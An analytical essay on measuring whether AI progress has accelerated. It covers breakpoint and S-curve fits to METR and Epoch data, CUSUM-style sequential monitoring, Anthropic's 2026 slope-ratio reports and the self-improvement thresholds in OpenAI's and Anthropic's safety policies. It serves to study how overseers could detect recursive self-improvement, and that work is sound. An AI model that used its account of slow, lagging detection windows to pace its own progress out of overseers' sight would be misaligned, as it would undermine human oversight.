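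Dividing the models into reasoning and non-reasoning also leaves a change of pace within the non-reasoning group. In its September follow-up, Epoch AI gives the best non-reasoning models a pace of 6 points a year, but its scores for them rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may account for part of this pattern. If it was a large one-off jump, the best score would stay flat while rivals caught up and then start rising again, and a search for breakpoints would place a bend near the end of the flat stretch. That would help to explain why the fitted date falls several months before the first reasoning models.

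### How METR's result depends on which models are included

A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted a straight line and a bent line to the logarithm of the record horizons. The bent line had the better BIC. To test this result, the author removed a random 20% of the models and refitted both lines, repeating the process a few thousand times. The bent line still had the better BIC, but a commenter with long experience of such fits predicted that the date of the bend would move by several months.

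The author then published the spread of dates. The median was late April 2024 (2024.31), and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. The 5th and 95th percentiles were the start of 2023 (2023.0) and mid-May 2024 (2024.36). The change therefore looks unlikely to have come much later than the median date, but it could have come more than a year earlier.

The real uncertainty is larger, because any two of these subsets share most of their models. For a simple average, estimates from random 80% subsets vary only half as much as estimates from fresh samples would. Epoch's first study, using a slightly different version of METR's data, put the break in October 2024, later than 95% of the dates in the reanalysis. Both analyses found a break, but neither dated it precisely enough to identify the cause from the date alone.

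METR doesn't need to fit a breakpoint to show that recent progress has been faster. It can fit a straight line from different starting years, as it did in January 2026:

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same release, gives another figure, tenfold growth a year. Two readers who each see only one of these figures could come away with growth rates that differ by a factor of nearly five. The choice of start date can also produce false findings.

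The 196-day figure mixes the old pace with the new. It is the least affected by METR's change of tasks, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new series gave exactly the same long-run doubling time as the old one, though its points lay slightly further from a straight line. The 89-day figure leaves out the old pace but is based on far fewer models, so the last few affect it a lot.

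METR's older task suite shows how large that influence can be. The horizon rose from 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, a doubling every 134 days. If the series stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier with a horizon of 162 minutes, the doubling time is 263 days.

### The S-curve reading

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a series ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits an S-curve about as well as exponential growth. An S-curve rises exponentially at first, grows fastest halfway up, at its inflection point, and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted an S-curve and found the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

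Most of the disagreement comes from how each team measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes, so a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds 16², or about 260, to the total, while predicting 2 minutes for GPT-2 instead of 2 seconds adds about 4. The most recent models therefore determine nearly the whole curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve had been fitted to minimise that number. It also has three parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

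Later results are strong evidence against the first curve. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection. At this curve's inflection, on 6 June 2025, the record was between o3's 91 minutes and the 137 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly 12 hours in February 2026. Part of that rise may come from METR's new suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about 7 hours at most. METR's stricter estimate for Opus 4.6, which excludes the public tasks, is only just above that.

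Epoch AI's ECI provides a separate check. The best score on it rose from 147.5 to 162.5 in the year after the supposed inflection. At Epoch's original conversion of about 5 points per doubling, this corresponds to an eightfold rise in the time horizon, while the S-curve allows only a twofold rise.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part curve, which is harder to test. It multiplies the ability of the basic model by a boost from reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve:

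horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fit placed the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, overall growth continued because gains from reasoning replaced those from base models just as base models were levelling off. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress should flatten.

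Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing exponentially, but at a falling rate, until the last one passes its inflection. On a logarithmic chart, the pace of such a product can only fall. The model can reproduce the upward bend of 2024 only by adding a new technology, so the fitted version switches reasoning on with o1-preview. The curve can therefore describe a past speed-up, but it can't predict when the next breakthrough will come.

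The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can't show which shape is right, but they do show that both forecasts were too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about three and a half hours by February 2026, which is half of even the stricter estimate for Opus 4.6.

An S-curve could still fit the scores with a higher ceiling and a later inflection. Far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so the scores provide little information about the ceiling until growth has begun to slow. The 2026 results therefore rule out the dated forecast but not a later plateau.

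### Could one artefact bend both measures?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both bend in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of a change of pace. According to the essay arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis, both would be distorted in the same way if their newer, harder tests separate models more sharply.

Longer tasks tend to require many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a much larger gain on the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a model completes each with 90% reliability, it finishes the whole task 35% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 95%, a gain of five percentage points, raises the success rate on the whole task by 25 points, to 60%. When models move from short tasks to long ones, steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a speed-up.

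The essay finds signs of this in both measures. On the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch's method pulls these estimates towards one another to keep them stable, and without that adjustment the difference is about twofold. On METR's suite, progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the very short tasks, roughly a quarter of the way through. A single curve also fits the short and long tasks badly. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, although solving more tasks should not lower a model's estimate.

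It is uncertain how much of the speed-up this could explain. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so it already corrects for much of the difference. If the newer benchmarks are twice as sharp but the index corrects for only a factor of 1.5, the estimate of the later pace is about a third too high. Correcting for that would lower Epoch's slope ratio from 1.9 to about 1.4. The unadjusted slopes are noisy, though, so the true correction is probably smaller.

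The flat stretch in METR's scale between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks could also have exaggerated progress around 2024. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), with scatter of about 6% of the spread between models.

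METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so its published figures are closer to a general ability score than to literal task lengths. The flat stretch changes what a horizon of 10 minutes means, but it probably didn't create the bend. But the match doesn't settle the essay's objection, because the statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted also assumes that every task separates AI models equally sharply.

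WeirdML shows no bend, which fits both accounts. The essay treats it as a rough control because it is a single benchmark that doesn't separate models very sharply, so it has no join between old and new tests. Epoch's explanation, that developers had not trained for WeirdML's restricted setting, also predicts no bend. A better test would follow models through 2023 and 2024 on one set of tasks that spans the whole range of difficulty and separates models equally sharply throughout. If the bend disappeared there, the joins in the measures would have caused it.

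## Judging a change of pace as new models arrive

The analysts who dated the 2024 bend had more than a year of scores from after it. Someone who suspects a bend on the day a model comes out has only one such score, and may not be able to wait for more if a safety decision depends on the answer. They also have to check again with every release, and each check is another chance to mistake noise for a change of pace.

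### Repeated looks and false alarms

A statistical test with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the analyst runs it once. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated what happens when an analyst reruns it as data come in. If nothing has changed, five evenly spaced tests give a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, ten give a 19% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as testing continues.

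Factories had the same problem with checking a production line. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), which engineers now call a cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart. The inspector keeps a running total S of how far results come in above expectation:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

Here z is the newest result's distance above its expected value, in standard errors, and k is an allowance, usually half the size of the shift the inspector wants to catch. Noise averages to zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total S back down. A run of somewhat high results pushes it up, even if none is remarkable alone. The inspector raises the alarm when S passes a limit h.

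Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The figures in the table are calculated assuming a record-setting model every two months, an allowance of 0.5, independent errors, and a real change that raises every later score by one standard error.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay before the alarm after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 years | 9 months |
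| 3 | 20 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 56 years | 17 months |
| 5 | 155 years | 21 months |

A factory that measures a part every minute would catch the change within about ten minutes at any of these limits. With six record-setting models a year, even the most sensitive limit takes nine months. That limit gives one false alarm every 6.5 years on a single measure, so an analyst who watches ten independent measures would get one about every eight months.

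Page's chart assumes that the inspector knows what to expect when nothing has changed. With AI trends, the analyst has to estimate the old line first. Chu, Stinchcombe and White dealt with that case in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996). The analyst fits the relationship on a baseline period of m observations, which must itself contain no break, and then adds up the prediction errors as new observations arrive. One of their rules raises the alarm when the total, divided by its standard error, exceeds

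√(7.78 + ln(n/m))

where n is the number of observations so far, including the baseline. This limit starts at 2.79, against 1.96 for an ordinary two-sided 5% test, and creeps up to 2.91 when the record has doubled in length. In return, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at 5%, however long the monitoring goes on. The result holds for long baselines. Anthropic's had eight models.

### The slope ratio of April 2026

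Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) introduced the AECI, which applies Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's because only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had advanced its own frontier and calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

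That is a wide range for a single quantity, and a one-off jump would explain it. Suppose that the old pace never changed and Mythos Preview was simply 5.8 points above the line, the figure that Anthropic gave a little later. On a trend of b points a year, a jump of J points in a late segment that lasts D years from the breakpoint gives an apparent slope ratio of

1 + J / (b × D)

The old pace was 13.6 points a year. From Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the formula gives 3.6. From Claude Opus 4.5, a little over four months before, it gives 2.2. Anthropic's chart shows 4.28 and 1.86 for those two breakpoints. The match is rough, but a jump produces the same pattern, in which a shorter late segment looks steeper. A real change of pace in early 2026 could also produce it, since an earlier breakpoint would mix the old and new pace in the late segment. With only one model after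 the bend, nobody could tell a jump from a change of pace.

Anthropic ran two checks. In the ablations, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. In the walk-forward analysis, it refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data that existed then. The second check matters for judging in real time because if every new model had looked like a break on its own release day, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic published no figures for either check, so outsiders can't tell how unusual Mythos Preview was. Even a result with no false alarms would be limited evidence, because a baseline of eight models provides only a handful of past release days on which to test the method.

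The company's greatest doubt concerned the choice of benchmarks. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few to pin down its score, and another reasonable selection could have made the jump look larger or smaller. Its verdict was that the trajectory had bent upward and that it did not know whether the bend would continue. (Its reasons for denying that AI had caused the bend are a separate matter.)

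The forecast depended heavily on whether the jump was a one-off or the pace had changed. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converted Mythos Preview's AECI score into a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours. METR's measure of time horizon had been doubling roughly every three months. If the jump was a one-off, eight more months at that rate would bring the horizon to about 250 hours, or six working weeks. If the pace had tripled, which is near the middle of Anthropic's range, the horizon would double every month and reach about 10,000 hours, or five working years, over the same period. METR could not check the 40.3-hour starting point at the time because its longest task took 30 hours.

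### Five more models

Nine days later, on 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it did not match Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a pace of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

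In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took Opus 4.7's return to the earlier trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, so the return suggested that Anthropic's progress had not otherwise sped up.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's research, since staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview only since 24 February. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on the output of Mythos Preview, the larger model. Without that help, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the line, in which case its place on the line would not show that the rest of Anthropic's progress was on its old course.

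Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on only 11 evaluations, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same set. Neither Opus model advanced the frontier, so neither counted toward the slope ratio.

The first real test came on 9 June with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39), compared with 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84) for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic argued that it should have been further above the line if gains had begun to feed into one another, and concluded that the line had shifted up once and then continued at its old slope. METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5 and found results "consistent with" a roughly on-trend advance, although its tasks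 were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5, and became the first Opus-class model above the old trend line. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read the score as a further change of slope. The Opus class gained about 8 points in the three months between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, where the old pace would have given fewer than 4. (The two scores come from different fits, so the 8 is approximate.) This weakens the explanation that size alone lifted Mythos Preview, which gives no obvious reason for an Opus model to rise above the line too. The gain may have come from methods that Anthropic first used on the larger model and later applied to the smaller one. That would still be a one-off jump, but the two classes would have made it at different times.

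By 1 September, Anthropic was more confident. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos Preview's jump as "a one-time event" that shifted the whole trend line upward without permanently speeding up later progress.

### Testing the one-time reading

Gains after April should be smaller if the jump was a one-off than if the pace has doubled for good, and both predictions can be compared with the published scores. The predictions below are calculated from the old pace of 13.6 points a year and the release dates.

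| | April to June (63 days) | June to September (84 days) | April to September (147 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the old pace | 2.35 | 3.13 | 5.48 |
| Gain at twice the old pace | 4.69 | 6.26 | 10.95 |
| Gain observed | 2.38 | 2.52 | 4.90 |

The observed gains are close to the old pace in both periods. But the June predictions for the old pace and for twice that pace differ by only 2.3 points, and each score's interval extends about 4 points either way. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gain from April to June has a standard error of 2.7 points. A gain of 2.38 points is then only 1.5 times as probable at the old pace as at twice that pace. Someone who considered the two paces equally likely in April should still have given the doubled pace a 41% chance in June.

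The June data ruled out the top of the April range, 4.3 times the old pace. At that pace, Mythos 5 should have gained about 10 points, and the observed gain is more than 60 times as probable at the old pace as at the faster one. The data did not rule out the bottom of the range, 1.86 times the old pace, or a doubling, which would produce almost the same gain.

The evidence is stronger over the whole period, because the predictions for the two paces grow further apart while the measurement error stays about the same. On the same assumptions, the total gain of 4.90 is 5.6 times as probable at the old pace as at twice that pace, which would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 15%. Anthropic's reading in September is therefore more likely to be right, but its case in June was weak.

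Compounding acceleration is harder to rule out than a single doubling of the pace. If the pace had started at 13.6 points a year in April and doubled every year, Mythos 5 would have gained 0.15 points more than on the old trend, and Mythos 5.1 about 0.8 more. The intervals published so far are too wide to show differences that small. Mythos 5's result is evidence against a fast feedback loop, in which each model speeds up the next one within months, but not against a slow one.

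### Shared errors and moving scores

The independence assumption is wrong because Anthropic fits all models together. If two models took the same benchmark, an error in estimating that benchmark raises or lowers both scores. Such errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gain is more certain than the separate intervals suggest. If accounting for these shared errors halves the standard error of the gain, the June result favours the old pace by 4.5 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

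The intervals are probably too narrow, though. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the spread. As with the random 80% subsets of METR's models, this spread can be about half the spread across fresh samples. Doubling the standard errors reduces the June evidence to 1.1 to 1 and the evidence up to September to 1.5 to 1, which is close to none.

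Anthropic could largely solve the first problem by subtracting the two scores within each of the 100 refits and reporting an interval for the difference. The system cards give intervals only for each model's own score.

The comparison is also biased, because the 158.91 for Mythos Preview is the highest score among its snapshots (versions saved at different points in training). The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which makes the next model's gain look too small. If the true figure were a point lower, the gain up to June would be 3.4 points, almost midway between the two predictions.

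Then there is the refitting at each release. Anthropic adds new benchmarks and recalculates every score, old models included.

| Model | Score at its release | Score in the September fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.29, from 67 benchmarks | 159.46, from 97 benchmarks |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1, from 40 benchmarks | 160.73, from 64 benchmarks |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 161.98, from 46 benchmarks | 161.98, from 46 benchmarks |

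Going by the scores published with each release, Anthropic's best Mythos model gained 0.69 points in twelve weeks, or 3 points a year, which would look like a near standstill. Within the September fit, the gain is 2.52 points, or 11 a year. Anthropic correctly notes that such shifts between fits are well within the error bars, but this shift of 1.8 points is more than half the gain expected at the old pace over the same twelve weeks. Gains are meaningful only between two scores from the same fit, so the table of predictions above uses a single fit for each of the two shorter periods. The total for the whole period combines gains from two fits, which makes it the least reliable number in the table.

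The April scores can't be subtracted from later ones. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic accidentally anchored the scale to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and corrected this with the Opus 4.7 card. A wrong anchor changes the scale's zero point or unit. Both cancel in a ratio of slopes, so the mistake did not affect the range of 1.86 to 4.3.

Anthropic was also inconsistent about which models count as frontier. In July it treated Opus 5 as non-frontier, although the model had nominally the highest score so far. In September it called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". The choice makes no difference here, because Opus 5 lies almost exactly between the two Mythos models in the September fit. But it could easily have mattered, and a rule written down in advance would have removed the doubt.

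### What to add up

Anthropic still discussed the slope ratio in its cards from May to July, but gave no new value for it, even after Mythos 5 entered the calculation in June. From June, it based its verdicts on each model's distance above the old line, which changes what an alarm would mean.

After a one-off jump, every later model is above the old trend line, so a CUSUM chart, which adds up the distances from that line, keeps climbing as it would after a small but lasting rise in pace. To detect a change of pace, the analyst has to add up something that returns to normal after a jump, such as the gain from one frontier model to the next, since only one gain includes the jump.

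The table shows both charts applied to Anthropic's three Mythos models, with an allowance of 0.5. The assumed standard error is 2 points for a score and 2.8 for a gain, and Opus 4.6 is placed on the old line.

| Model | Points above the old line | Running total of distances | Gain beyond the old pace | Running total of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
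| Mythos 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

With the limit at 4, the chart of distances raises an alarm in June and the chart of gains never does. Both results are correct, because the first chart tests for a shift in level, which had happened, and the second tests for a change of pace, which the gains since then show no sign of.

The lack of an alarm on the second chart is only weak evidence against a change of pace. If the pace had doubled in April, the running total of gains would have reached 1.9 in June and 2.5 in September, still well short of the limit of 4. A limit of 2 would have caught the doubling in September, but it would also produce more false alarms. A score that is too high inflates one gain and reduces the next, so the errors in successive gains are linked, and the delays in the earlier table are only a rough guide to this chart.

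The slope ratio could also have served as a test if Anthropic had published updated values with the same breakpoint. When the slope is measured from Opus 4.6, a one-off jump of 5.8 points gives a ratio of 3.6 in April, 2.3 in June and 1.7 in September, falling toward 1 after that. A lasting doubling of the slope from Opus 4.6 onward gives a ratio of 2 on every date.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

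Anthropic's public series leaves out some of its models. METR estimates that, with unreleased models taken into account, the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope. This is the strongest evidence against reading the change as a one-time jump, but the jump itself accounts for much of the increase. If the models are evenly spaced, adding a single 5.8-point jump in April to a trend of 13.6 points a year raises the slope of a line fitted from October to September to about 1.7 times the old pace. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The pace since April with unreleased models included would distinguish a one-time jump from a sustained speedup, but the public cards don't give it.

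METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 are also mixed. In a statement that Anthropic reprints, METR said the model's results on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, were consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills needed for AI research. But it thought Anthropic might have trained its models for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on two other tests, which required more judgement and open-ended reasoning. An index that averages many benchmarks could stay on trend even while the skills that matter most for further acceleration improve faster.

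Anthropic was less certain than the phrase "one-time event" suggests. The same card mentions early signs of potential acceleration and lower confidence than in earlier reports. It also says that Anthropic's internal indicators lag, so the company would have difficulty measuring a very recent speed-up. A model's score reflects research done in the months before its release. If Anthropic's work sped up in the summer of 2026, the effect would appear in its models' scores in the autumn at the earliest, and it would take several of those scores to trigger an alarm on a chart.

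### Keeping the old line or redrawing it

A company that tracks only its own models may miss progress elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute reported newer results above both trends but judged it too early to tell whether they marked a new trend.

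The two estimates correspond to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year, a slope ratio of 1.7. A result above the steeper line is more striking than one above the old line, because the steeper line already allows for the first speed-up. But if the institute refits its trend to include the new results, the line will steepen again, and the next model may look ordinary. An analyst who refits the trend after every release could therefore go through a long acceleration without seeing a model far above it.

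Chu, Stinchcombe and White's method avoids this by fixing the baseline before monitoring begins. Since June, Anthropic has done much the same by ending its dotted line at the last frontier model before Mythos Preview. However, any error in a fixed line's slope matters more the further the line is extended. If the old pace estimated from eight models is wrong by 2 points a year, the extended line is off by about 1 point after seven months and by 4 points after two years, which is most of the jump.

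## Safety thresholds that require a speed-up to last

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies each include a threshold for AI progress speeding up to a stated multiple of an earlier pace. The companies want to detect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research well enough to speed up the development of their successors, which then speed up development further. Each company therefore has to decide how long the faster pace must last before it counts.

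### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of concern for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The upper level, Critical, means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI treats either of two signs as enough to establish it.

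One is a leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which should appear before progress speeds up. The other is a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. It requires a model to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Its example of the shortened time is four weeks, so six months at that rate would bring six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

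OpenAI is replacing this framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 wording still appears to be the latest it has published.

OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI could decide that quickly because the cybersecurity threshold concerns what a single model can do, unlike the fivefold test, which requires comparing models to see how fast they are improving.

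### Anthropic's doubling and the word "sustained"

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The acceleration has two conditions:

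- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

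Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, their combined effect is a ninefold improvement a year, and doubling that rate gives an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement a year.

Anthropic has revised this test several times. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and in March 2025 it separated dramatic acceleration from the ability to automate entry-level research. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, so in April the company specified that it meant capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). A July revision addressed cases where AI speeds up research but not overall progress.

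The word "sustained" comes from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe the test as a "sustained, AI-attributable 2×" acceleration. It does not appear in the July threshold, and no entry in the policy's changelog mentions a minimum duration. The policy's three generations apply only to the old pace and do not set how long the new one must last. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation, though someone who read only the cards would think it had to wait for a lasting change of pace.

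The choice of baseline affects the threshold nearly as much as the doubling does. Epoch AI first estimated that the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after it. Doubling the earlier pace gives 16.6 points a year, which the industry had nearly reached by the end of 2025, while doubling the later one gives 31. The February wording, with its 2018–2024 baseline, suggests the lower figure. The July wording suggests the higher one, if Anthropic thinks the progress since 2024 happened without significant help from AI.

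### What the two wordings leave open

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A "generational" improvement, with o1 to o3 as the example | "Aggregate" capabilities, with no index named |
| Baseline | Progress in 2024 | The expected rate or the fastest earlier rate, whichever is higher |
| Start of the window | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length of the window | "Several months" | None in the policy |
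| A slow month | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

In OpenAI's example, a fifth of the time could mean three and a half weeks or six weeks, depending on which release the interval is measured from. o3 came out about four months after o1 but seven months after o1-preview, an early version of o1.

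A slow month causes a similar problem. Suppose progress runs at six times the 2024 pace for five months and at the 2024 pace for one. The six-month average is 5.2 times the 2024 pace, which meets the threshold if OpenAI uses the average, but not if every month has to qualify. If a slow month restarts the count of months, a long acceleration could go on without ever meeting the threshold.

Both companies apply their own tests. A board committee oversees the decision at OpenAI, as *Managing frontier AI risk* still described in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models. Otherwise, the policy requires a full outside review only if a report is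 heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has already judged to be over the threshold. Outside review would therefore normally come after the company had made its decision.

### The price of waiting

If AI progresses at r times its old pace for D years before a company acts, AI will have advanced as much as it would have in r × D years at the old pace.

| Time before the company acts | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at five times the old pace |
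|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 years 6 months |
| 9 months | 1 year 6 months | 3 years 9 months |

Six months of progress at five times the old pace equals 2.5 years at the old pace. On METR's long-run trend, the time horizon doubles every 207 days, so it would grow about 21-fold in 2.5 years. On the trend since 2024, as METR estimated it in January 2026, it would grow more than 1,000-fold. It is unclear from OpenAI's baseline of "equivalent progress in 2024" which of these trends applies.

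The delay before acting is longer than the window, because scores lag behind research. If the lag is three months, a six-month window delays action until nine months after the research sped up.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of progress, measured at the old pace, would occur before the threshold was triggered. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times its old level and stays there. If the pace instead grew exponentially to five times its old level over a year, that year would bring 2.5 years of progress and the six-month window another 2.5, so the threshold would be triggered after five years of progress. A threshold set at double the old pace, with no waiting period, would be triggered five months in, after about seven months of progress. Requiring the doubling to last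 six months would delay the trigger to the eleventh month, after 2.2 years of progress.

### How long a company needs to wait

It makes sense to wait and see whether a speed-up lasts because a one-off jump looks like a faster pace at first, as Claude Mythos Preview's did in April 2026. A company that had halted development then would probably have done so in response to a change that didn't last.

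The necessary wait depends on the size of the speed-up. After a jump of J points on a trend of b points a year, the average pace since the breakpoint stays above r times the old pace for

J / (b × (r − 1)) years

Mythos Preview's jump was 5.8 points, on a trend of 13.6 points a year. Progress at double the old pace would take five months to put the score that far above the old trend, and progress at five times the old pace would take five and a half weeks. Measurement error also matters less for a large speed-up, because six and a half weeks at five times the old pace puts the score as far above the old trend as six months at double the pace.

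OpenAI therefore requires a fivefold speed-up to last a long time, even though a speed-up that large takes the least time to confirm. Two or three months should be enough, especially since a new generation every four weeks would provide two or three models to measure. Confirming a doubling takes at least several months, and even the five months of scores up to September 2026 did not rule out a doubling at Anthropic.

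According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, even a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error. The evidence given is an Epoch AI estimate of how fast training algorithms improve, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that interval differ about threefold, so the objection applies better to a doubling than to a fivefold change. The other objection is that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or explains how to recognise an equivalent one. This is harder to answer, because more precise scores won't help if nobody has agreed which scores to use.

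How long a company should wait before treating a speed-up as sustained also depends on what it will do next. OpenAI would halt development, so a false alarm could lose it months of work and perhaps its position in the market. Anthropic's planned response is mainly stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and published reports. It commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors or when those competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic can therefore act on weaker evidence.

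A company could also use two thresholds instead of choosing a single waiting time. The first, based on weak evidence, would trigger extra monitoring and outside review, and the second would trigger a halt. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses might be sensible, but it has not set any for automated research.

### A fixed level instead of a pace

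The critique proposes replacing OpenAI's test with a commitment to halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critique concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and treats the advance commitment as the important part.

A threshold based on a capability level has one large advantage over one based on the pace of progress, which is that measurement error delays it by about the same amount of progress however fast AI is improving. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about a factor of two either way, so a trigger based on the model's time horizon could fire about one doubling too late. If a threshold instead requires a six-month wait to confirm that a speed-up has lasted, more progress happens during the wait when AI is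 improving faster.

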